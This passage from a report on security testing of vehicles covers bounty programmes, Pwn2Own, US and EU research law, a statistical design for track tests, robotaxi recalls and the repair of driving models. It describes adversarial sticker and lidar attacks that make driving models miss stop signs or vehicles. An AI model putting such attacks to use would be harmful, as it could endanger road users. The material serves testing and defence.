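| Contest entrants | Products announced in advance | Each attack that works on the day | The organiser |
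| Academics | Bought or rented cars, public models | Salaries and grants, which depend on papers | The researchers |

### Insiders, hired testers and strangers

A company's own red team can run tests that outsiders can't. Zoox's security team altered recordings of real driving to make more than 50,000 variants and ran them in simulation, according to Conference Intel's *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle Resilience* (2025), a machine-written summary of the team's conference talk. Some variants ended in collisions, which the team traced to a bug in the software that predicts what other road users will do. But a red team works for the people who want to launch the car, and those people decide what it may publish. According to the same summary, the team gave few details in the talk.

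Hired testers get paid whether or not they find anything, so they can spend a week on a dull component. The client chooses the component and normally owns the report. Škoda has a similar arrangement for bounty hunters, who can work on cars at the factory if they sign a secrecy agreement on entry and a handover form for each car. They don't have to buy a car, which is the largest expense of independent research.

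*Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program* describes how Curry bought a Model 3 in 2019, spent long sessions with it in his garage and found a flaw that earned him $10,000. Most bounty hunters earn much less. BMW Group offers up to €15,000 for a flaw in a car's locks or immobiliser, but its current programme has accepted nine of 480 reports and paid €5,900 in total, or about €12 per report submitted. Many of the rejected reports may have been poor, and others may have described flaws that BMW already knew about, which it doesn't pay for.

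Academics have the most freedom to publish and usually the worst access. They also gain more professionally from new attacks than from carefully repeating old ones, and failed attacks are hard to publish. Commercial laboratories can sometimes spend longer on a target. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *0-Days & Mitigations* (2019) describes a year of work on BMW cars, done without inside information, that uncovered 14 vulnerabilities. BMW began fixing them in 2018 and finished distributing the fixes six months after the lab's report.

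### What contestants attack at Pwn2Own Automotive

At Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest that the Zero Day Initiative runs in Tokyo, teams attack vehicle equipment for prize money. The contest paid $886,250 for 49 previously unknown flaws in 2025 (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*, 2025) and $1,047,000 for 76 in January 2026 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). The average payment per flaw fell from about $18,100 to $13,800, still far more than BMW's average of €656.

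The organisers publish failed attempts as well as successful ones. Childs, for example, lists a failure among the first day's 30 entries. Bounty programmes and academic papers rarely report failed attempts, so readers can't tell from them how often skilled people fail.

The contest also shows how often people find the same flaw independently. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 3* (2026) explains that the organisers call it a collision when an entry uses a flaw that another team has found or that was already known. Seven of the 13 winning entries on the last day of the 2026 contest involved at least one collision. That suggests criminals could have found some of these flaws even if nobody had published them, although the teams had all prepared for the same short list of products.

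All 13 entries attacked touchscreen units or electric-car chargers, and none tried to mislead a camera or a lidar. One team won $20,000 for making a charger run the video game Doom. Contests suit attacks that visibly work on a table within minutes, so stickers that fool a camera on only some approaches to a junction would make a poor entry.

Contest entrants get a firm publication date, because the organisers give makers 90 days to release a patch before disclosing the details of a flaw. The 90-day rule comes from Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), which covers a sister contest for ordinary computers.

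### What bounty programmes leave out

None of the seven vehicle companies compared here lists sensor spoofing or adversarial stickers among the flaws it wants reported, and several exclude them in practice.

Waymo takes part in its parent company's bounty programme but excludes its vehicles and driving system. Under the programme's rules, which Google publishes, outsiders can earn money for reporting flaws in Waymo's websites and phone apps. Riders who tamper with a car may lose their accounts or face legal action. Cruise, a robotaxi company that GM owned, used to accept reports about its vehicles but did not pay for them.

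Tesla's *Product Security* limits research to the security mechanisms of its touchscreen software, its energy products, the gateway between the car's internal networks, and the control units that Tesla develops. An intrusion into the driver-assistance computer could qualify. An attack using stickers probably wouldn't, because it doesn't defeat a security mechanism. Under an older version of the terms, Tesla could also reduce the reward for an attack that was unreliable or needed unusual conditions, and both are true of many physical attacks.

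Rivian lists remote control of a vehicle among the scenarios that worry it most, but its bounty excludes the vehicles. Researchers can look for a route to the car only through its apps and servers. Mercedes-Benz accepts research on cars only if they are stationary and away from public roads, and it excludes physical testing. Woven by Toyota's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also excludes physical attacks. General Motors rejects reports of theoretical damage without concrete evidence, so an attack demonstrated only on a public model would probably not count.

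| Company | Does the programme cover vehicles? | Sensor spoofing and stickers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | Excluded with the vehicle | After reasonable notice |
| Tesla | Yes, some parts | Not listed | After a reasonable time |
| BMW Group | Yes | Not mentioned | With consent |
| Rivian | Not in the bounty | Excluded with the vehicle | With written consent |
| General Motors | Yes | Not mentioned | After a confirmed fix |
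| Mercedes-Benz | Yes, if stationary | Physical testing excluded | No specific rule |
| Woven by Toyota | Yes, as products | Physical attacks excluded | With permission |

AI companies have had the same difficulty with their models. OpenAI wrote in its older bounty terms on Bugcrowd that problems with a model's behaviour "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its *Safety Bug Bounty* still excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's rules, but may reward other flaws that have a specific remedy and could directly harm users. Google (2023) went further for its AI products, accepting reports of some adversarial inputs and of theft of a confidential model's exact weights. Google's example suggests that a carmaker could write similar terms for a sign detector.

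The publication rules may matter more than the money. GM forbids researchers to publish until it confirms a complete fix, even if no completion date exists. Someone who joined the programme and found a sticker attack that no software change could stop might never be able to tell anyone. Woven by Toyota asks researchers not to reveal even that they have made a report, and Lucid Motors has also barred publication. These rules are reasonable for a flaw the company is about to repair, but if the company can't repair it, they keep the finding from other carmakers and road authorities that would need it. A researcher who suspects such a weakness is better off testing a rented car outside the programme, even though that means giving up the programme's legal protection.

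### US law and its gaps

Researchers outside a programme face two main American statutes. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including a car's software. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that this applies even to research. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes unauthorised access to computers.

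In 2015 the Library of Congress granted a DMCA exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, according to Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015). GM had opposed efforts to legalise such research, according to iFixit, but opened its own reporting programme soon after the exemption was granted. In the latest round, the Librarian renewed every earlier exemption that someone had petitioned to keep, effective 28 October 2024, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201*. NTIA, the federal agency that advises the Copyright Office on these rules, lists security research among the permitted activities. Exemptions last three years, so researchers will need another renewal in 2027.

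The exemption doesn't cover every reason for examining a driving model. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), although NTIA had supported it. The Register of Copyrights said the researchers' problems came from companies' control of online platforms rather than from copyright law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption to study AI for purposes other than security probably remains illegal.

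A researcher who buys a car and breaks the encryption on its pedestrian detector is doing security research if the aim is to find out whether an attacker could hide a pedestrian. The work may not count as security research if the aim is to find out whether the detector misses children more often than adults, even though the researcher opens the same file and the answer matters at least as much. Putting a sticker in front of the camera bypasses no lock, so the DMCA shouldn't prevent it in either case. In 2024, the Copyright Office created an exemption for people who want to read a vehicle's operational data, which Finnegan describes as including diagnostics and telematics. This data could help a tester establish what the car did, beyond what appeared on its screen.

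The CFAA has no such exemption. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It defined this as testing or correcting flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and demands payment for silence. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

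Companies can fill part of this gap with a safe harbour. Tesla agrees not to treat approved researchers' access to registered cars as unauthorised under the CFAA if they follow its rules. Researchers must alter only vehicles they own or have permission to use, and report within seven days any flaw that involves functions outside the registered car. GM makes a similar promise, and if somebody else sues a researcher who followed its rules, GM will confirm that they did so if asked. Neither company can waive a supplier's rights, and Mercedes-Benz tells researchers that it can't permit them to reverse-engineer third parties' code.

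Most of this doesn't apply to robotaxis, because a passenger hasn't acquired the car and Waymo hasn't authorised anyone to test it. Putting stickers on a public road sign to see how passing cars respond is illegal in most places and could injure people who hadn't agreed to be part of a test.

### Europe, and the researchers whom Newag sued

Belgian law gives security researchers more protection from prosecution than American law does, but less freedom to publish. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for flaws in an organisation's systems without permission, if they mean no harm, do only what is necessary and promptly report what they find to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. In exchange, they may not publish their findings without the centre's consent. Protection varies across Europe because criminal law remains mostly national.

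Copyright law is more uniform. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors that affect its operation. This helps an owner who wants to repair a machine, but it is less clear how far it helps a researcher who wants to publish what the code contained.

In 2022, four Impuls trains belonging to an operator in Lower Silesia, Poland, would not start, according to Railway Technology. Newag had built the trains, but the operator had sent them to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). The mechanics couldn't find the cause and brought in three members of a hacking group called Dragon Sector. The researchers got the trains running after analysing the software for two months, as INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer* recounts.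 They announced that they had found undocumented code that locked the trains.

Private reporting would have made little sense here, because it relies on the maker wanting to remove the flaw, and the researchers believed that Newag had put the lock there. Polish antitrust authorities and prosecutors took up the matter. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that Newag meanwhile sued SPS and the researchers for defamation and copyright infringement. SPS prepared a counterclaim for an apology and for the cost of the idle trains.

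The copyright trial opened on 28 August 2024, with Newag demanding almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). Newag also admitted that the researchers had not modified the trains' software, Woźniak reports in *Newag admits*. The admission matters for safety as well as copyright, because passengers would have more reason to worry if strangers had rewritten the software than if they had only read it. Despite the admission, the researchers still had to defend themselves in court against a claim that few individuals could pay. They had worked at the request of the workshop maintaining the trains, which is more permission than most independent researchers have.

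### The case for letting outsiders in

Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that developers' own testing misses flaws that outsiders would find, and that AI has much weaker arrangements for reporting flaws than software security does. The paper covers general-purpose AI, not vehicles. They recommend standard report forms with agreed rules for testing, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and include a safe harbour, and a system for passing reports to every company that may be affected.

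This applies well to driving models. A broad programme would accept reports of sticker attacks that have no obvious fix, and a shared reporting system would alert other carmakers that use a similar detector. But unlike most chatbot tests, a test on a car may endanger people nearby by sending a two-tonne vehicle into the wrong lane.

Road safety is the makers' best objection to outside testing. Hyundai Motor America's *Vulnerability Disclosure* reasonably forbids research that could endanger passengers or other people. But Mercedes-Benz requires the car to stay still, so researchers cannot test whether it would stop at a junction. A closed track would protect the public equally well and allow that test. Companies could offer researchers track days with a safety driver, much as Škoda already offers to let them work in its factory.

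Trade secrets are a weaker objection to testing than to publishing everything a tester sees. Zoox has asked NHTSA to keep some of its material confidential indefinitely, and Maddox, a senior director at the company, described that material as for internal use only. But a tester doesn't need those documents to drive a car towards an altered sign. For white-box tests, which do require access to the model, an independent laboratory could sign a confidentiality agreement and publish the results without the weights, as long as the agreement didn't let the company block publication.

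Makers also complain about unverified claims, and they have some grounds, since BMW accepted nine of 480 reports. A badly designed demonstration can damage a company's reputation or make it spend months on a weakness that doesn't exist in its product. The remedy is to agree on what counts as a good test. This would also help researchers, because companies would find it harder to dismiss a sound result.

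### Designing a test that could change somebody's mind

Suppose an independent team and a robotaxi company want to know whether stickers can make the company's car drive through a stop sign. They should first describe the attacker, for example a person with a printer, $500 and a month to prepare, who can watch the cars from the pavement but knows nothing about the car's AI model. If the stickers then fail, readers know which attacker the result covers. A team that had the model's weights should report that separately.

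The test needs a closed site, a safety driver or remote stop, and foam dummies in place of pedestrians. It also needs a map of the site, because some cars may compare detected signs with a map. On an unmapped track, such a car could lack a defence it has in the city, and the test would make the attack look too easy. If the map contains the stop sign, the team can test the complete system, then remove the sign from the map to see how much the defence depended on the map.

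The car should run the same software as when it carries passengers, with its usual sensors, tracking and braking controls, and the team should record the software version. The car should approach the printed pattern at ordinary speeds, not at the 5 mph that Wang and colleagues used in their rooftop test. The team should do separate runs at midday, at dusk and under headlights, since some printed patterns work only in certain light.

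Runs with a clean sign show how often the car fails without an attack. The team should also test a sign with plain stickers of the same size in the same places. If the car fails on these too, it has trouble with partly covered signs, and an attacker could exploit that without machine learning. The fix might also be different, since training on dirty and damaged signs could help. The team should do the runs in random order, so that a change in the weather doesn't affect only one kind of sign, and check between runs that the car hasn't kept a sign in its memory.

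Controls matter most when the results are close. Suppose the car misses the clean sign in 2 of 20 runs and the altered sign in 6 of 20. That is three times as many failures, but if the stickers had no effect, six or more of the eight failures would still occur with the altered sign about 12% of the time by chance. The team would need more runs before claiming that the stickers had an effect.

Testers should decide beforehand what counts as system-level success, for example that the car crosses the line without stopping. If they choose the measure afterwards, they can easily find one that makes the results look impressive. Trying many attack designs and reporting only the best has a similar effect. If a car misses a sign by chance in 5% of runs, and a team tries 20 useless designs once each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work. The team can use such trials to choose a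 design, but must then test it in new runs.

### How much three failed attempts can rule out

In the rooftop test, 28 of the 30 combinations of stickers, sign and car failed all three times. Three failures are too few to rule out a high success rate for a given combination.

A 95% exact interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the lower end is zero. The upper end is the rate at which *n* straight failures would happen only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, and setting this equal to 0.025 gives *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). For three runs, the upper end is about 71%, so stickers that would defeat the car on two approaches out of three could fail three times in a row by chance.

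| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 368 | 1.0% |

Pooling the 84 failed runs from the 28 unsuccessful combinations would put the upper limit at 4.3%, but only if every combination has the same success rate. The two combinations that always worked suggest that the rates differ. If all 30 had shared the overall success rate of 6.67%, the chance of any combination succeeding three times out of three would have been below 1%.

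Lowering the limit to 1% takes 368 runs without a successful attack. At five minutes a run, that is about 31 hours on the track for one design, one speed and one kind of light. A company can move much of this testing into a simulator, but then has to show that the simulated camera reacts to ink and sunlight as the real one does. A sensible compromise is to search widely in simulation and use the track time for the attacks that came closest to working.

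Even real runs can provide less evidence if they are made under the same conditions. Ten passes on one sunny afternoon share the same sun angle, camera and printed stickers, so they may all fail for the same reason. To estimate how many independent runs a test is equivalent to, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the runs within a group are. With ten runs on each of ten days and *ρ* at 0.3, the 100 runs are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3.6% to roughly 13%. Testing on more days would help more than adding runs on the same day.

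### What passing a test means

A successful attack shows more than a failed one. If an altered sign repeatedly makes the complete car drive through the junction at normal speed, and the clean sign never does, the weakness exists, and the company can't dismiss it because other attacks failed. A pass only puts an upper limit on how often the tested attack works under the tested conditions against one version of the software.

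An attacker can use an attack that the red team didn't test. Suppose one sticker design in 200 would reliably fool a certain car. A red team that tries 20 designs has a 90% chance of missing every design that works and reporting a pass. An attacker who can try 1,000 designs has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The red team could therefore do everything correctly and still falsely reassure the company. With access to the model, it could improve its chances by searching for the most effective design instead of trying designs blindly.

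In ordinary safety testing, a company that samples enough weather can estimate how often rain will cause trouble, because rain falls regardless of the car's weaknesses. An attacker, however, looks for a combination of junction, hour and pattern that the tests left out. A company can prove that some limited software has certain properties, such as never sending a command outside a permitted range, but a finite number of track runs can't prove that no sign anywhere will fool a learned detector.

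A pass also means less once the software changes. Retraining may remove one weakness and introduce another, so the company should repeat at least the attacks that came closest to succeeding before it releases a new version. If it tells the public that the car passed, it should also publish the kind of attacker it assumed, the number of runs and the software version. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a claim that the car "resisted adversarial attacks" is based on only three slow drives through an empty car park.

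## How fixes reach vehicles, and which flaws cannot be fixed

After testers find a weakness, the maker has to develop a repair and get it into every affected vehicle. A robotaxi company can install new software across its fleet within days but may need months to work out what the software should do differently. Another maker may have the repair ready and then wait years for owners to bring their cars in. Some hardware flaws cannot be fixed with a software update.

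### Four routes to a repair

The quickest fix is a change on a server. The two automakers whose login console still had its default password fixed the flaw in about two hours, and the change protected every car at once.

Zoox issued an over-the-air software update in July 2026 after one of its robotaxis drove into smoke from a fire. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the empty vehicle entered the emergency scene on 20 June, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with a remote operator guiding it. Zoox told NHTSA about the incident on 25 June, investigated the cause while its engineers wrote new software, and decided on 7 July to issue a recall. It released the update to all 105 affected vehicles on 15 July, 25 days after the incident.

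A recall through dealers has more steps. The maker has to identify the owners, write to them and supply the dealers, and each owner then has to book a visit. An owner who doesn't know what the repair is for may put it off. This may have happened with six recalls of the Bendix EC80, a brake controller for heavy trucks. The recalls updated the controller's firmware for safety reasons. The National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), a trucking industry body, later found that the update also closed security flaws, according to The Trucker's *NMFTA research finds Bendix EC80 safety recalls also address critical cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). An attacker could exploit these flaws wirelessly by injecting signals into the data link between tractor and trailer. The earliest recalls have recall numbers from 2024, but NMFTA first published this line of research in December 2025, so for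 most of 2025 a fleet manager had little reason to connect the recalls with hacking.

Fixes that require new hardware take longest. On American freight trains, a device on the last wagon exchanges radio messages with one in the locomotive. The rear device accepts brake commands without adequately checking who sent them, as CISA explains in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025). The weakness is in the radio protocol that both devices use, so the industry plans to replace the protocol and the equipment together.

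### Exposure in vehicle-days

A vehicle-day is one vehicle left unrepaired for one day. The total depends on both how fast a maker produces a repair and how many owners get it. Suppose 100,000 cars share a flaw, and we count vehicle-days for a year from the day the maker receives the report. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Route | Days until the repair is ready | Cars repaired within the year | Average further wait for those cars | Vehicle-days of exposure |
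|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server change | 2 | 100% | None | 0.2 million |
| Over-the-air update | 30 | 90% | 10 days | 7.25 million |
| Dealer recall | 60 | 70% | 100 days | 22.15 million |
| Hardware replacement | More than 365 | None | | 36.5 million |

With the over-the-air update, all 100,000 cars wait 30 days for it to be written, a total of 3 million vehicle-days. The 90,000 cars that install it wait another 10 days on average, adding 0.9 million. The other 10,000 stay unrepaired for the remaining 335 days of the year, adding 3.35 million, almost half the total. Writing the update in half the time would save 1.35 million vehicle-days, but halving the number of cars that never install it would save about 1.6 million. A maker that measures only how quickly it releases updates could therefore overlook the larger saving.

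The measure counts a car in a garage the same as one in traffic, and a theft the same as a brake failure. It is useful for comparing ways to fix one flaw, but not for comparing different flaws.

### Robotaxi recalls in 2026

Waymo and Zoox own all the robotaxis they recalled in 2026, so they didn't have to persuade anybody to install an update. The recalls followed mistakes the cars made in ordinary traffic, not attacks, but the companies had to diagnose and repair the faults much as they would a security flaw.

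| Problem | Vehicles | Events | First limits on driving | Software update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (Waymo) | 3,791 | 20 April | Same day | Still in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones (Waymo) | 3,871 | 11 April to 18 May | April, then wider limits on 19 May | 16 to 29 June |
| Heavy smoke (Zoox) | 105 | 20 June | After 7 July | 15 July |
| Police hand signals (Waymo) | 4,488 | 8 May | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November |
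| Closed freeway lanes (Waymo) | 4,488 | 1 October to 9 November | November | Still in development in November |

The flood recall had the fastest response. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars still had the flawed software, but they were much less likely to meet the conditions that triggered the flaw.

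Fixing the construction-zone problem took several attempts. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and began installing new software four weeks later.

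Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which cites the new filing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. Waymo attributed the recall to "unusual circumstances" and reported no collisions or injuries. The circumstances may have differed from those in May, so the June update may have worked for the cases it was designed for.

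The hand-signal repair was slow for a different reason. A Waymo car stopped when an officer told it to, but then lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars 182 days after that crash. A company that owns its fleet can install a repair in days or weeks, but its engineers must first work out how a car should act on an instruction from somebody it can no longer see.

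An installed update can also leave the problem partly unsolved. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo said every affected car had the remedy in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened since then (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That count doesn't by itself prove the update failed, since the cars had a full year to make more mistakes. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, but that period included the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

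The slow repairs would have been more worrying if these had been attacks, because an attacker, unlike a flood, can adapt to a fix. An attacker who saw that Waymo had corrected its cars' response to one arrangement of cones could try another.

### When a security flaw becomes a safety defect

US recall law covers defects that create an unreasonable risk to safety, and it has no separate category for security flaws. A flaw that reveals where a car is parked is serious for the owner, but it generally won't lead to a recall unless it also makes a crash or an injury more likely. A flaw that gives a stranger control of the brakes can lead to a recall before anybody has misused it. Chrysler, for example, recalled Jeeps in 2015 after a demonstration of such a flaw.

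The robotaxi filings suggest that a company needs to see very little harm before it recalls a vehicle. Zoox found only one event of its kind and no injuries, and the flood recall also followed a single event, with nobody in the car. In both cases the trigger was outside the vehicle, so a carmaker couldn't easily argue that stickers on a stop sign are irrelevant because they alter the sign and not the car. It could better argue that sticker attacks are unlikely, since roads will certainly flood again but nobody has shown that criminals put adversarial stickers on signs. A regulator could answer that the reasonable level of risk is lower for a failure that somebody can cause at a chosen junction. A dispute over stickers and recall law would probably be decided on these arguments about risk.

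The manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA after it makes that judgement. Waymo decided on the flood recall on 24 April and reported it five working days later, on 1 May, the date in NHTSA's (2026) acknowledgement. For the construction zones, the first event was on 11 April, but Waymo did not make its decision until 8 June. The five-day limit did not apply during those 58 days, although Waymo was restricting its cars for part of that time.

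Manufacturers may also repair a security flaw through a recall without telling owners. Ben Gardiner, who worked on the Bendix research at NMFTA, praised the speed of the recalls but argued that fleets should know about the security effect so that they can assess their own risk. The objection that such a notice points attackers to trucks without the update is reasonable for the first few weeks. But after a year, the trucks still without the update probably belong to fleets that need a stronger reason to act.

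### When an update needs new approval

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, an authority may have to approve a fix before it reaches any car. UN Regulation 156 has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). It applies to cars, trucks, trailers and some farm vehicles if their software can be updated. The vehicle-software company itemis says the regulation covers both wireless updates and those made by cable in a workshop.

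The maker needs a software update management system, which is a set of processes for planning, checking, recording, protecting and delivering updates. Officials audit these processes and interview the people involved, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the British approval authority, VCA. The testing company UL explains that the maker must also be able to restore the previous state if an update fails or stops halfway.

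The regulation links software to approvals through an identifier called the RXSWIN, short for "RX software identification number". The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so a maker might give its steering software an identifier that starts with "RX79" and ends with the maker's own code for that version. The maker must be able to show which software versions in the car each identifier covers. An inspector who reads the identifier can check whether the car has the software the authority approved.

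Suppose a carmaker wants to fix three flaws. The first is in the server behind its phone app, and fixing it changes nothing in the approved vehicle. The second is in the steering software, and a programmer fixes it by adding a check on incoming messages. If the carmaker can show that the steering still performs as approved, it records the assessment and installs the update. The third is in the camera model used for automatic emergency braking, which Regulation 152 covers, and the carmaker fixes it by retraining the model. If retraining changes the distances at which the car brakes, it may affect an approved characteristic, and the carmaker needs an extension of the approval or a new one before it sends the update.

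This protects owners from a rushed repair that weakens the brakes, but it can also delay an urgent repair. It is unclear how much time it adds to security repairs. Repairs to learned models are the most likely to be delayed, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in situations very different from the one that prompted the repair.

Governments still disagree about how the system should work. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a company's update processes and another had approved the vehicle, and it proposed that a single authority do both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom warned that this would have large consequences for makers that use several authorities. France proposed adding software identifiers to more than a dozen other regulations and letting makers seek separate approvals for software in new cars and in cars already on the road.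 GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) records that the carmakers' association OICA doubted that identifiers in every regulation would add much. Germany's point seems the most important for security, because an authority that discovers a badly managed update should have the power to act on it, even if another authority issued the certificate.

### Repairing a learned model

Since a learned model has no faulty line to correct, engineers have to change its behaviour through training.

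Developers start by reproducing the failure with the same stickers, software version and light. Then they gather training images of stickered signs at various distances and angles, other designs that exploit the same weakness, and stickers on walls, parked cars and other kinds of sign. If every sticker in the training data appears on a stop sign, the model may learn to associate stickers with stop signs, and an attacker could then use stickers to make it detect a stop sign that isn't there instead of missing a real one.

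After retraining, developers compare the new model with the old one on ordinary scenes to check that it hasn't become worse at something else. They repeat the safety tests with the complete driving software, because a better detector can still cause errors in a planner designed around the old detector's outputs. Finally, they release the new version in stages. Waymo took two weeks to install its June update on 3,871 cars, though it didn't state in its filing how much of the repair involved retraining.

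Checking a retrained model for lost accuracy can show whether the repair is worth making. Suppose the old model misses 0.5% of clean stop signs and 90% of stickered ones, while the retrained model misses 0.7% and 20%. If one approach in 100,000 is to a stickered sign, then in a million approaches the old model misses about 5,000 clean signs and 9 stickered ones, while the retrained model misses about 7,000 and 2. Retraining reduces the total number of misses only if more than about one approach in 350 is to a stickered sign. But an attacker can choose a dangerous junction, so engineers can't treat all misses as equal. The sensible response is to keep working on the model until it recognizes more stickered signs without missing so many more clean ones.

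Measured results for this trade-off on complete vehicles are scarce. *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025), from a project at TraCR, a US centre for transport cybersecurity, describes attacks on four models that build an overhead view of the road from a car's sensors. The tests used images from the CARLA simulator rather than complete vehicles. They scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses objects or reports false ones.

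| Model | Attack | Score for cars | Score for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, cameras only | None | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BEVDet | Adversarial sticker | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BEVDet4D, which also uses the previous frame | Sticker in the latest frame only | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| BEVDet4D | Sticker in every frame | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DAL, cameras and lidar | Sticker | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DAL | Sticker and a specially shaped object | 0.00 | 0.00 |
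| BEVFormer, a different design | None | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| BEVFormer | Sticker designed against another model | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Xie and colleagues discuss four possible fixes: adversarial training, comparing lidar with camera output, filtering the images, and using several independently trained models. Despite the word "patching" in their title, they didn't measure the effect of any of them, including what a model gains or loses from retraining. They identify the extra computing as a major obstacle but give no figure for it.

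They come closest to testing a defence when they attack only DAL's cameras. With its lidar still working normally, DAL scored about as well as BEVDet did on clean images. Its score fell to zero only when they added an object designed to disturb the lidar as well. This suggests the second sensor helped, but they don't report DAL's score without an attack, so it is unclear how much accuracy the camera attack removed. The clean scores they do report were also low. A manufacturer with a better model might lose less accuracy under attack, or have more to lose when it retrained the model.

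### Limiting the danger before a repair

A company can often make a failure less dangerous before it understands the cause. Waymo kept cars off freeways, and Zoox strengthened its measures to avoid active fire scenes. If a robotaxi company learned that stickers could hide a stop sign from its cars, it could mark every permanent stop sign on its map and require the car to stop there even if the camera doesn't detect the sign. This would protect only against hidden signs. To guard against fake ones, the car would have to give less weight to signs that are missing from the map, including a real one that a road crew put up that morning.

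A slower car has more chances to register a sign before reaching it and needs less road to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a steady deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 21 metres from 16 metres per second, and in about 5 metres from half that speed. Xie and colleagues also tested the attack on a simulated car that accelerated to 16 metres per second whenever it detected nothing within 20 metres. The sticker and the lidar object hid the vehicle ahead, and the car hit that vehicle. Even without an attack, a car driving by that rule could not have stopped for a stationary obstacle that first appeared 20 metres ahead. A lower speed limit would have given the car some room to stop after a late detection, though not for an obstacle it never detected.

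Slowing down is a poor remedy on a freeway because a slow car endangers faster traffic, which is a good reason to withdraw from freeways, as Waymo did. Restricting where cars drive works best when the company knows where the danger is. Floods occur on low ground in heavy rain, and road agencies usually plan construction in advance, but an attacker can put up a printed image at any junction. Someone could also exploit the restrictions by reporting false attacks until the company withdrew its cars from a district.

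Some of these protections aren't available to owners of private cars. A carmaker can switch off a driver-assistance feature remotely if the car is connected and the law permits it, but it can't order the driver to avoid a particular road. Switching off the feature also removes whatever safety benefit it had.

### The railway flaw that outlasted every deadline

On 10 July 2025, CISA published its advisory on the flaw in the end-of-train devices, CVE-2025-1727. An attacker who sent false brake commands could stop a train suddenly or cause brake failure. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025), the industry had known about the problem for 20 years, about eighty times as long as a 90-day deadline.

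The Association of American Railroads was working on new equipment and protocols when CISA published its advisory, and the committees responsible for them knew about the flaw. Siemens, one of the affected manufacturers, said it planned no software fix. Because the flaw was in the protocol, Siemens could offer no countermeasures for its own products and referred operators to CISA for general guidance.

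The fix is difficult because the two devices must use the same protocol. If a railway installed a rear device that accepted only authenticated commands, an old unit in the locomotive could no longer control it. If the new device also accepted the old commands, an attacker could still use those. The first new devices therefore add little protection by themselves, and the railway gets the full benefit only when it can switch off the old protocol. A retrained AI model, by contrast, improves each car that receives it.

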